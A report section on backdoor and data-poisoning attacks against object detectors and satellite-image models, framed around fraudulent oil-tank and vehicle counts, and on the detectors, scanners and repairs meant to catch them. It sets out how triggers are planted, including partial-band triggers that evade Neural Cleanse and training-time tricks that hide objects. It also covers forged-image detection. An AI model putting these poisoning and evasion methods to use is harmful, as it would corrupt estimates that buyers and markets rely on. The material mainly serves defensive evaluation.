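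### Poisoned counts and misplaced boxes

Some models estimate a number directly, and the closest experiment to a poisoned stock count used pictures of crowds. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attacked models that produce a density map, in which each person adds a total of 1 spread over a few pixels, so the sum of the map is the count. To make a model undercount, the researchers deleted the marks for some of the people in the poisoned training images. To make it overcount, they added extra marks nearby.

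Small patches barely changed the count, even with 20% of the training images poisoned. A density map is as large as the image, and a small patch has little influence on the count when a crowd fills the picture. A pattern such as rain was effective when blended faintly over the entire image. In the researchers' illustration, the model's count is half the true number whenever the rain appears. The attack worked on five crowd-counting models and withstood three defences that prune or retrain the network.

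The same method could plausibly make a model count 200 cars in a car park that holds 400. But an attacker can't physically paint rain over a whole car park, so they would have to alter both the training images and each new image of the site.

Object detectors draw a box around each object and label it, and a backdoor can corrupt either the box or the label. *ODPure* (2026) describes three kinds of failure: an object gets the wrong label, a real object goes undetected, or the detector reports a "ghost" object that isn't there.

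*OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shifts the bounding boxes in poisoned training images so that the detector misplaces boxes when the trigger appears. The shifted boxes take in extra background, which the researchers say helps the backdoor work on very small objects. The attack also changes the objects' classes. The researchers tested it on two sets of overhead images, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR, both of which include storage tanks, and report better results than earlier attacks.

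A shifted box would not change a count of cars, because each car still has one box. It could change the estimate of a tank's fill level if the software measures shadows only inside the box. The tank from the background section has an inner shadow 10 pixels long and an outer shadow 25 pixels long. If the shifted box cuts five pixels off the outer shadow, the tank appears 50% empty (10/20) instead of 40%, and the estimated volume falls from 300,000 barrels to 250,000.

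The table shows what each kind of error would do to a car park with 400 cars if it affected a tenth of them, and to the site with four identical tanks if it affected one.

| Error | Car park with 400 cars | Site with 1,200,000 barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 360 cars and 40 other vehicles | 900,000, if the system ignores the mislabelled tank |
| Vanished object | 360 cars | 900,000 |
| Ghost object | 440 cars | 1,500,000, if the ghost gets an average reading |
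| Same object detected twice | 440 cars, if the system counts both | 1,500,000, if the system counts both |
| Shifted box | 400 cars | 1,150,000 in the example above |

Double detections are common. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, repeated earlier attacks on everyday photographs. One attack was meant to change an object's label, and the three detectors reported the false label for more than 99% of triggered objects, which is near-perfect success by the usual measure. But they also reported the true label for 45% to 76% of those objects, so a system that counts every box could overcount.

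Making objects vanish was less reliable. One earlier attack hid 29% of objects from one detector, 44% from another, and 98% from the third. Poisoning more of the data helped little unless it also badly damaged accuracy on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in an object detector.

An attacker who controls the training process can do much more. The same researchers penalised the model during training for recognising triggered objects. With half the training images poisoned, the model missed 97% to 98% of triggered objects in everyday photographs. In photographs of real traffic signs with physical triggers, it missed 60% to 85%. Further training on 50 or 100 clean images mostly failed to remove the backdoor. For a stock service, a model bought from outside or trained by a contractor is therefore a greater worry than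 a few bad pictures in a training set.

### The TNO test on military vehicles

*AutoDetect*, by researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, comes closest to a military inventory. They collected 1,456 public images containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and battle tanks. Most of the images were taken from the ground, none by satellite, and the vehicles were relatively large in the frame.

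The researchers put a small, colourful patch in the top left corner of some training images and relabelled every vehicle in those images as a military truck. They then trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and repeated the test with patches from 10 to 50 pixels wide. They measured performance on clean images with the F1 score (out of 100), which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found.

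| Detector | Poisoned share | Attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

With 20% of the images poisoned, at most one attempt in ten succeeded. The highest success rate, 52.2%, required poisoning 40% of the images, and that model's F1 score on clean images fell to 71.5. The researchers think the owner would probably notice this drop. Larger patches did not consistently work better than smaller ones, so an attacker would have to find a good combination by trial and error, probably without access to the victim's model.

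Even these success rates overstate how well the backdoor worked. The models also mistook vehicles for military trucks in clean images, often as frequently as in images with the patch. The researchers therefore suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors and the patch had little effect. An attacker who wanted to disguise vehicles at one depot would end up with a model that makes the same mistake everywhere, including on the customer's test images.

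Suppose a depot holds 100 battle tanks and 100 trucks. If the model misclassifies half of the tanks as trucks, it reports 50 tanks and 150 trucks. The total is still 200, so only a check of the count for each type would find the error.

### How AutoDetect looks for patches

The TNO researchers also built a detector, AutoDetect, that searches a training set for patches before anyone trains a model on it. AutoDetect needs only the images, so it works the same way whichever model the owner plans to train.

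1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, learns from ordinary photographs. It rebuilds familiar textures well and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. The user runs a small set of clean images through the autoencoder. Comparing each original with its rebuilt version gives an error for every pixel.
3. A square of 25 by 25 pixels slides across each image, and the software averages the error inside it at every position. It then fits a bell curve to all these averages.
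4. The software repeats the process for an image under suspicion and keeps the highest average.
5. If that average lies far enough up the bell curve, the software flags the image. The researchers suggest a threshold at the 95th percentile or above.

Suppose the average errors in clean squares have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The 95th percentile is then about 7.3 (4 + 1.645 × 2). If a patch fills the square and the autoencoder rebuilds it with an average error of 12, the software flags the image. But a patch of 10 by 10 pixels covers only 16% of the square. With an error of 12 inside the patch and 4 around it, the square's average error is 5.3, so the image passes.

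Even in a clean image, the worst square will usually have a higher error than a typical square, so users would do better to set the threshold from the worst squares of known clean images.

The researchers tested AutoDetect on their vehicle images and on two large sets of everyday photographs, COCO and VOC2007. Every image appeared once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch in a random place. The table gives the AUROC scores.

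| Method | COCO | Vehicle images | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

PAD locates and removes patches. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where it looks for defects in nearly identical products. Three other factory inspection methods scored about 0.5 on COCO, no better than guessing, probably because everyday scenes vary far more than parts on a production line. TRACE is only loosely comparable because its figures come from an earlier paper and it tests a trained model's behavior instead of searching the training images.

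AutoDetect also needs less computing power than PAD, which was so slow that the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the COCO images and a quarter of VOC2007.

### What AutoDetect misses

The high scores depend on the sliding square being close in size to the patch. On COCO, a 25-pixel square scored 0.965 against a 25-pixel patch, 0.802 against a 20-pixel patch and only 0.527 against a 15-pixel patch. Shrinking the square to 15 pixels raised the score against the 15-pixel patch to 0.831. The test barely detected a 10-pixel patch at any setting, with a best score of 0.632. Since a defender doesn't know the size of the attacker's patch, running the test with several square sizes seems sensible, although each extra run could add false alarms.

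The researchers doubt that very small patches can poison a model well enough to matter, but with 30% of the data poisoned, their highest success rate, 39.4%, came with a 10-pixel patch. In aerial photographs with pixels 0.6 m wide, 10 pixels span 6 m on the ground and 25 pixels span 15 m. The smaller mark would be easier to paint beside a storage tank and harder for AutoDetect to find.

Detection also depended on the patch's appearance. A chessboard pattern, with its sharp contrasts, was the easiest to detect, and a picture of a banana on a white background was the hardest. All the patches were added digitally, so the scores don't show how well AutoDetect would find a printed or painted patch in a real photograph.

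AutoDetect would probably miss other kinds of poison. The researchers expect it to perform poorly against attacks that don't use a patch, such as the faint change of tint that Dräger and colleagues introduced. It also doesn't use labels, so it cannot detect a shifted box or a false fill level. The researchers did not check whether removing the flagged images produces a sound model.

The method needs a small number of clean images from the user's own field to set the bell curve. For the vehicle images, 99 were enough, and a person could check those by hand. Satellite images may be harder. Tank roofs, containers and parked cars are small and often contrast sharply with the ground, so an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs might rebuild them badly and raise false alarms.

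In a test on VOC2007 images, half of them poisoned, AutoDetect classified 95% correctly with its threshold at the 95th percentile. If only 1% of a training set were poisoned, and a detector caught 95% of the poisoned images but wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, only about one in six flagged images would be poisoned.

### How much poison an attacker needs

The studies differ widely on how much poisoned data an attack needs. At one extreme, *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) used triggers adapted to each picture and succeeded on every attempt after poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs with one label each.

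| Study | Task | Poisoned share | Poisoned images | Result with the trigger | Performance on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* | Label small photographs | 1% | 500 | 100% success | 90.6% accuracy |
| Dräger and colleagues, AID | Label overhead scenes | 30% | 1,500 | 96% success | 94.7% → 91.7% accuracy |
| Dräger and colleagues, UC Merced | Label overhead scenes | 30% | 315 | 73% success | 95.7% → 92.2% accuracy |
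| Lanier and colleagues | Recognise images with buildings | 30% | about 1,100 | Accuracy 3–4% below normal | 95–97% of normal accuracy |
| *AutoDetect*, YOLOv10 | Find and label vehicles | 20% | under 300 | 5–10% success | F1 94.9 → 87.9–92.2 |
| *AutoDetect*, YOLOv3 | Find and label vehicles | 40% | under 600 | 52% success at best | F1 94.2 → 71.5 for the best attack |

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. A model that gives a whole image one label needs to learn only one link between trigger and label. An object detector detects many objects in an image, mostly from the pixels around each one, so a patch in a distant corner may have little effect. The attacks also differ in what they change. Lanier and colleagues left the labels correct, and their attack failed even with 30% of the images poisoned.

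The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share. Dräger and colleagues poisoned 30% of both scene collections, which meant 315 images in UC Merced and 1,500 in AID. The white square succeeded in 45% of attempts on UC Merced and 94% on AID. The collections also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. If the number does matter more, small test sets like TNO's make poisoning look harder than it would be against a large commercial set.

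The studies also define success differently. Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer, whereas TNO counted only vehicles that the model classified as military trucks. TNO's success rates would have been the same or higher if it had counted any wrong answer.

None of the overhead-image experiments establishes the minimum share of training data that must be poisoned for an attack to work. Dräger and colleagues chose 30% as a compromise, because more poison generally made the attack stronger but harmed the model. With a faint trigger on UC Merced, accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% with 10% poisoning to about 63% with 40%. TNO's result is not a minimum for object detectors in general either, since *SSL-OTA* (2024) reports high success with only 0.5% of the data poisoned, against detectors built on models first trained on unlabelled images.

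False labels are easier to find in a spot check when they make up a larger share of the dataset. If 20% of the labels are false, a person who checks 20 random images has a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only 1% are false, the chance is 18%, and the person would have to check 299 images to raise it to 95%.

A person who compares images with their labels can still catch this poisoning when the trigger is hidden, because a tank farm labelled as a tennis court looks wrong. False fill levels, which none of these experiments tested, are harder to catch because nobody glancing at a photograph can tell that a tank recorded as 70% full was really 60% full without the operator's gauge reading.

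## Tests that look for hidden behaviour in trained models

A company that buys a finished model often doesn't see the training images, so it can't screen them with a tool such as AutoDetect. It has only the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the model's answers to test images. Since ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors, the buyer has to inspect the weights or search for the trigger.

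Much of the public evidence on such tests comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests in which research teams wrote detectors and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had never seen. The testers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors.

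### Weight analysis

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, and weight analysis looks for the traces. One simple version works on models that sort images into classes. The last layer of such a model has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger pushes every kind of image into one class, that class tends to end up with unusually large positive weights. The test adds up each row and checks whether one total stands out:

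Q = gap between the highest total and the next ÷ range of all the totals

If a model with five classes has row totals of 10, 11, 11.5, 12 and 19, the gap between the two largest totals is 7 and the range is 9, so Q is 0.78. For five values, a Q above 0.71 marks an outlier at the usual 95% level. The model is therefore suspect, and the class with the total of 19 is probably the attacker's target.

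Most teams took many more measurements, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, and trained a second model to tell clean models from poisoned ones. This detector is usually fast and needs no images. But it has to learn from many clean and poisoned models of the same kind, which the buyer of a single tank-counting model is unlikely to have. Detection is easier if the seller adapted a known public model, because the buyer can subtract the original weights and study only the changes.

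Large models are harder to judge by weight analysis, because a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes. An attacker who knows about the test can also adjust the weights to look normal. An alarm does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because the analysis gives only a probability and does not identify the trigger.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known early method, starts with clean images and takes each of the model's classes in turn. It looks for the smallest change that makes the model put all the images in that class. In the notation of *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2024), a study of satellite-image models, a mask *m* marks the pixels to change and a pattern Δ gives their new values:

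altered image = (1 − *m*) × image + *m* × Δ

choose *m* and Δ to minimise: error in reaching the class + λ × size of *m*

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. A backdoor is a shortcut into one class, so that class should need a much smaller mask than the others. Suppose the smallest masks for five classes cover 60, 280, 300, 310 and 330 pixels. The median is 300 pixels, and the median distance from it is 20. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 30 pixels. The 60-pixel mask is 240 pixels below the median, or about eight of these units, well beyond the usual cut-off of two.

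The search takes a lot of computing time, especially for object detectors, where any object in the picture might be the target and the model proposes many boxes. In an earlier TrojAI round, existing tools, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average to scan one object detector. The method also relies on the trigger being small and consistent, so it may miss a tint over the whole image. One TrojAI team showed that an attacker can also make these searches fail by shaping the model's response around the trigger.

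### Round 13 and its aerial images

The TrojAI round closest to stock counting was round 13, in February 2023, which tested object-detection models. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists 128 models for the teams to train on, 192 for the test and 192 held back, while the final report gives 121, 185 and 180. Each team's detection program had ten minutes of computing time per test model.

Some models were trained to find invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and others were trained on DOTA, a collection of aerial images with labelled ships, vehicles, storage tanks and other objects. The round used three model designs, but training was unstable for one of them, DETR, so NIST built no aerial models with it.

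The backdoors had four kinds of effect, which translate easily into stock terms.

| NIST's name | What the trigger does | What happens to the stock count |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Changes an object's label | An item is misnamed: a tank becomes a roundabout, and its oil leaves the total |
| Evasion | Deletes an object's box | An item is missing: the tank and its oil both vanish |
| Localisation | Moves a box sideways, up or down by its own size | An item is moved: the number of tanks is right, but the software looks for shadows on the ground next door |
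| Injection | Adds a box around the trigger | An item is invented: a painted mark counts as a tank |

Some triggers affected only the object they were on, while others affected every object of that class in the picture. Some worked only in the right colour, texture, shape or position. NIST included harmless lookalikes to make sure that detectors weren't just reacting to odd shapes.

Results varied widely:

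| Detector | What it examines | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Triggers it reconstructs | 0.93 |
| Confusion statistics | Which classes the model mixes up when shown candidate triggers | 0.76 |
| Weight statistics | Summary figures for the weights | 0.75 |
| Linear weight analysis | Individual weights | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient analysis | How candidate triggers would pull on the weights | 0.51 |

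The teams may not all have used the same set of models, so small differences mean little. But the gap between ODSCAN and the rest is large. It comes from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, and it saves time by narrowing the search:

1. It uses a few clean images to choose the pairs of classes that an attack most likely involves, such as "tank" turning into "roundabout".
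2. It places a candidate patch on or near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch to push every box the model proposes towards the second.
3. After a few steps, it keeps only the boxes that respond strongly and continues with those.
4. It flags the model if the finished patch works often enough and the model is confident enough in the wrong answer.

ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds to scan a model. In the last step, success rate alone may not separate clean models from tampered ones, because researchers can find patches that fool a clean model more than half the time, while a reconstructed trigger may work in only 50% to 70% of attempts. ODSCAN therefore uses the model's confidence as well as the success rate.

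Linear weight analysis scored up to 0.96 in round 10, which used two model designs and one set of everyday photographs. In round 13, which used more designs and several image sources, it was hardly better than guessing. Weight statistics did better in round 13 but lost their speed advantage. They took about 34 hours for the whole set, compared with under an hour in every other round reported for that method.

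All these scores mix aerial and street-scene models. A detector could do badly on the aerial models and still score well, so even ODSCAN's 0.93 is only indirect evidence about models that count tanks.

### Eight defences against backdoors in satellite-image models

The 2024 study tested only models for overhead images. It used EuroSat, which contains about 27,000 small satellite images of ten kinds of land cover. Each image records 13 bands of the spectrum, including infrared. The researchers added a bright square to 10% of the training images and relabelled them as rivers. This trigger worked on every attempt, at every size from 2 to 10 pixels across, and the models stayed about as accurate as before on clean images.

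Most of the eight known defences tested failed most of the time, even with the square in all 13 bands. Neural Cleanse did best on a model design called EfficientNet, where it found the backdoor in five of nine cases. Four other methods together succeeded in six of 36 cases.

The researchers then put the square in only some of the bands. They identified the six bands the model relied on most to recognise rivers, and tested those six and the other seven separately. The table shows the number of successes for three defences. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. GangSweep uses a generative model to reconstruct triggers, and fine-pruning removes parts of the network that clean images barely activate.

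| Defence | All 13 bands | Six most important bands | Other seven bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 6 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GangSweep | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Fine-pruning | None | None | None |

STRIP detected the partial-band attack in eight of 18 cases, so the claim in the study's abstract that no method could defend against it is too strong, although no defence was reliable. Hiding the trigger in a few bands helps the attacker evade Neural Cleanse, which assumes that the trigger is in every band. In one example, this assumption led the method to reconstruct a much larger trigger than the real one. The result resembled what Neural Cleanse finds in a clean model, so it stayed below the alarm threshold.

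A stock service that uses ordinary colour photographs has only three bands to check. The finding matters more for services that use infrared bands, where an analyst wouldn't see the trigger in the normal colour picture. However, the attacker would need to alter the image files, because it is hard to paint a mark that appears only in chosen bands. EuroSat's pixels are 10 m wide, far too coarse for counting cars, and the models labelled whole scenes, so the study is weak evidence about models that find individual objects.

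### Watching a detector's raw predictions

An object detector first produces many overlapping guesses and then discards the duplicates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that a buyer examine the guesses before the duplicates are discarded. In a clean model, each class's share of the guesses roughly matches its share of the training labels. A backdoor disturbs this match, even in images without a trigger.

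Their method, DistScan, counts the raw guesses on a few hundred clean images and measures how far the shares differ from those in the training data. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is a class's share of the training labels, *q* its share of the guesses and *a* the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*a*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*a*)

For example, a model's training labels might be 60% cars, 30% lorries and 10% tanks. If its raw guesses are 58%, 31% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0004. If they are 40%, 20% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09, and the excess of tanks may indicate what the backdoor does.

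Wang and colleagues tested 288 models trained on everyday photographs. In the attacks, a single trigger could make a model mislabel every object in a scene, miss them all or detect many objects that weren't there. DistScan classified 97% of the models correctly on average. ODSCAN, the winner of round 13, classified every model as clean and so scored 50%. It looks for a patch that makes a model mistake one particular class for another, and these attacks don't target a particular pair of classes.

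The 97% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same models. But DistScan's AUROC, which doesn't depend on that threshold, was 0.91 to 1.00. On 360 further models with other attacks and designs, its AUROC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan is sensitive to its settings. For one common detector design, using whole photographs instead of cropped objects cut accuracy from about 96% to 68% on one of the two image sets.

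DistScan has two weaknesses that matter for stock counting. First, the buyer needs the class counts of the training data, which may have to come from the seller, and a dishonest seller could supply counts that match the poisoned model's predictions. Second, a model that detects only storage tanks has one class, so the class shares of its predictions cannot shift, however many tanks it misses or falsely detects.

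### Clean models that look poisoned

Models can develop weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. A tank detector could likewise learn to associate tanks with bare ground and miss one surrounded by grass. A backdoor detector can flag such shortcuts as backdoors, and the report calls them "natural trojans".

The testers treated a clean model as a candidate if at least half of the teams had misjudged it. Round 10, which tested object detectors on everyday photographs, had eight candidates among its 72 clean models. The testers didn't establish that all of these had a real weakness. In some rounds, the candidates had more often undergone strong adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately distorted images, so protecting a model against one attack may make the test for another less reliable.

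A buyer shouldn't dismiss such a false alarm. If a small patch reliably hides tanks from the model, a fraudster can use it whether or not anyone planted the weakness. Trigger inversion is more helpful than weight analysis in this case because it produces a patch the buyer can test.

### What a clean result is worth

The risk that remains after a clean result depends on how common backdoors are among the models on offer. ODSCAN was 94% accurate across 594 models from TrojAI's two object-detection rounds. If it is equally accurate on clean and poisoned models, and 100 of every 1,000 models on offer have a backdoor, it would pass 846 of the 900 clean models and wrongly pass six of the poisoned ones. A buyer whose model passed would then face a risk of about 0.7%, compared with 10% before the test.

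That holds only for backdoors like the ones in the contest. ODSCAN classified every model as clean in tests of the whole-scene attacks, so the risk of such an attack after a clean result would still be 10%.

Detectors often do poorly outside the conditions they were built for. One team's detector did well in TrojAI's third round but badly on models from the second and fourth, although all three rounds involved classifying images. Reese and colleagues conclude that moving a technique to a new field, such as from images to language, took substantial work and often failed. NIST's *Results* warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset tested. A buyer should therefore ask which model designs, images and triggers a test has covered.

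Detectors may also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. TrojAI's testers took the four best detectors from a language-model round, all with a perfect AUROC, and tried them on less reliable backdoors. In the worst case, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. In another language task, the typical drop was less than 0.05. A fraudster may not need a reliable backdoor. If a satellite photographs a tank every week, a trigger that works 30% of the time would still produce about 16 false readings a year.

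No TrojAI round included a model that estimates a quantity, such as how full a tank is. A backdoor that makes a 60% full tank read as 70% doesn't change a label or remove a bounding box, and no one seems to have tested whether any of these methods would detect it. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that such a model has no backdoor. The buyer would probably learn more by comparing the model's readings with gauge measurements at the sites that matter most.

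### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored repairs by how much of the backdoor they removed and how much accuracy they preserved:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

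In the contest for image classifiers, pruning weights scored 0.52 for fidelity. The attack still worked 24% of the time, and the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor fell to 51%, so repairing a model as a precaution can damage it. Another method scored at least 0.94. It compares the activity inside the model with the activity that 300 reference images produce, and corrects it before the model produces its output. This reduced the attack's success rate to 7%. In a separate test, using reference images from a different field raised the success rate from 18% to 29%. The method also had to be trained on 288 street-sign models, half of them poisoned, and nobody has assembled such a collection for tank detectors.

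In the satellite study, the researchers retrained models on correctly labelled images that carried the reconstructed trigger. When they knew which class the attacker had chosen and the trigger was in all the bands, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 10% at best. When the trigger was in the six most important bands, the rate mostly stayed very high.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. A company with its own labelled images could avoid relying on the seller's weights by training a new tank detector from scratch, but it would have to be sure that it could trust those images.

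## Benchmark tests of detectors for fake and edited satellite images

A company that trains its own tank detector, or only runs one, still has to decide whether each image it receives is genuine. A forgery detector can score the whole image, as the background section described. For localisation, it scores every pixel instead. These scores form a mask, an image of the same size that is bright where pixels look altered. Applying a threshold to the mask marks each pixel as altered or not, so an analyst can see whether the altered area includes a tank.

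Many localisation methods also use the mask to score the whole image. Abady, Cannas and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images*, describe several ways to do this. The simplest is to average the mask, but a small edit almost vanishes in the average. Suppose an image of 650 by 650 pixels contains a pasted object 32 pixels wide. If the object's pixels score 0.9 and the rest average 0.05, the whole image averages 0.052, barely more than a clean one. Another method measures how far the brightest pixel stands out:

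score = (highest value − average) ÷ √(variance ÷ highest value)

If the genuine pixels have a standard deviation of 0.02 and never exceed 0.15, this gives about 17 for the edited image and 2 for a clean one. But a single genuine pixel wrongly scored at 0.9 would raise a clean image's value to about 40, so one stray pixel can cause a false alarm.

### What gives a fake away

Many fakes come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. GANs tend to get edges and complex textures slightly wrong, and the small filters that build the image can leave regular patterns in it. *Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector designed around these faults. It cuts each image into small blocks and uses filters to separate fine detail from broad areas of colour. Fine detail was more useful for detecting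 fakes in untouched images, but broad areas were generally better after the researchers added noise or compressed the files. They kept the F1 score above 95% by selecting the filters that worked best, though someone checking a suspect file may not know how it was processed. Their images had pixels about 4 m wide, so a 6 m tank shadow would cover less than two of them.

Other methods look for breaks in sensor noise or processing. Each camera sensor leaves its own slight noise pattern, which an object pasted from another camera's picture interrupts. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) warns that such traces are easy to disrupt, and that matching them requires the camera or other images from it. Abady and colleagues describe a method that applies the same idea to black-and-white satellite images. Its networks estimate which satellite took each patch of an image, and it marks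 patches that differ from the image's average. Its pixel-level AUROC was 0.857. It would presumably miss a tank copied from another picture by the same satellite.

Radar images may be less exposed to that problem. *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization* (2022) notes that even images from one radar satellite can carry different processing traces. Its method trains a network to extract these traces as an image-wide pattern, in which a pasted area has a different texture. In tests, the overlap between the area it marked and the area actually altered averaged 67% of their combined area.

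A fake image can also be internally inconsistent. The colour and infrared bands of a real image are related, but the generators of 2022 usually produced each band separately. Their images also typically had 8 bits per pixel, while many satellite products have 10 to 16. Abady and colleagues suggest checking whether shadows match the sun's position at the recorded time. If a forger took the 15 m high tank described in the background section from an image with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon and pasted it into one with the sun at 45 degrees, its shadow on the ground would be 11 m too long. But if the forger lengthened only the shadow inside the tank, the outer shadow would still be correct and the tank would appear to hold less oil.

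The last kind of cue can be used without knowing how forgers work. The detector learns what genuine images look like and flags whatever doesn't fit, much as AutoDetect does with patches in training data.

### Why methods for photographs struggle

Satellite images are made very differently from phone photographs. Many satellites record long strips of pixels as they move, and software then joins the strips, corrects them for the terrain and projects them onto a map. These steps leave traces that are absent from the photographs used to build detectors for ordinary cameras. File formats, compression and the number of bands also differ.

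In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that others had trained on ordinary images. They used three test sets from GDD, a collection of 18,410 real, fake and edited overhead images released in November by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The better version of AIDE classified 73% to 83% of images correctly. A version of Co-SPY classified only 55% to 61% correctly, and on one test set it flagged 67% of the genuine images as fake.

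Training on overhead images helped both detectors on the kinds of image they had trained on, where AIDE reached 99% and Co-SPY 95%. On images from new sources, the retrained Co-SPY did slightly worse than a version trained on ordinary images (69% against 73%). So training on satellite images is not enough if those images differ too much from the ones the user receives.

### Two early tests

For *Deep fake geography* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues made the first well-known research collection of fake satellite images. They used CycleGAN, a GAN that translates images from one style into another, to turn a street map of Tacoma, Washington, into satellite images that looked like Seattle or Beijing. The roads and buildings stayed roughly in their true positions. GIJN's *Deepfake Geography* explains that the buildings in the Beijing version look dark because the software added shadows like those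 of Beijing's taller buildings.

To detect the fakes, the researchers trained a support vector machine on 26 features of each image's colours, spatial structure and frequencies. Later papers disagree about the result. Chen and colleagues give an F1 score of 83%, while Abady and colleagues list 95.3%. Chen's own method reached 100% on the same collection, which suggests that the fakes were easy to spot for a program trained on similar ones.

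Yarlagadda, Güera and colleagues (2018), in *Satellite Image Forgery Detection and Localization Using GAN and One-Class Classifier*, had earlier tried a detector trained without forged images. They cut 30 genuine images from Landsat, a US satellite programme, into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild them. A second model then learned the range of compressed values that genuine patches produce. The detector treated patches outside that range as suspicious and scored each image by its most suspicious patch.

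The test used 50 images with pasted-in objects, such as aircraft and clouds, and 50 unaltered images. The AUROC was 0.797 for objects about 32 pixels wide, 0.920 for 64 pixels and 0.972 for 128 pixels. Landsat's pixels are 30 m wide, so even the smallest objects would span almost a kilometre. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the detector could find edits to a single tank.

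The method also seemed good at localisation, with a pixel-level AUROC of at least 0.90. Yet Abady and colleagues report an area under its precision-recall curve of only 11.7%, which is roughly the share of marked pixels that are really forged, averaged over thresholds. The two figures are compatible because so few pixels are forged. A 64-by-64-pixel object covers about 1% of an image. If a detector marks 90% of the forged pixels and 5% of the genuine ones, it marks 3,686 forged pixels and 20,920 genuine ones, so only 15% of the marked area is forged.

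Later detectors trained only on genuine images raised the score to between 21.9% and 59.9%. A detector trained on forged examples reached 95.3% on the collection Yarlagadda and colleagues had used, but such detectors may perform poorly on new kinds of forgery. Another network, trained to find areas made by GANs, had an average AUROC of 0.918 on familiar data and 0.667 on other data.

### The 95% result and unfamiliar images

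*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, November 2025) compared two common network designs using 138,064 images. A convolutional network works from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer compares every part of the image with every other. The transformer classified 95.11% of the test images correctly and the convolutional network 87.02%. On a test set of about 6,900 images, the transformer made about 340 errors and the convolutional network about 900.

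The convolutional network sometimes flagged genuine pictures of deserts, cloudy ocean and other scenes with little structure. The transformer did better on these, apparently because it used the overall layout. In one fake industrial site, it focused on the storage tanks and pipelines, and Yerzhanuly attributes its correct answer to their overly regular spacing. That cue would be risky for an oil service, since real tank farms also have identical round tanks in neat rows. The study doesn't report how often the transformer flagged genuine tank farms.

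Nearly all the images came from DM-AER, a collection of fakes made with one GAN, and the rest came from Bo Zhao's collection. The test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the test could not establish Yerzhanuly's claim that the transformer is robust to changes in the data.

GDD offers a better test. Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on each of four collections in turn and tested them on all four. The table gives the range of scores across the detectors. Each score is the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on fake ones, so guessing would give 50%.

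| Trained on | Score on the same collection | Average score on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Bo Zhao's images | 98–100% | 50–70% |
| DM-AER | 70–100% | 53–74% |
| RSFAKE-1M, a million images with newer fakes | 88–98% | 48–77% |
| GDD | 65–99% | 54–86% |

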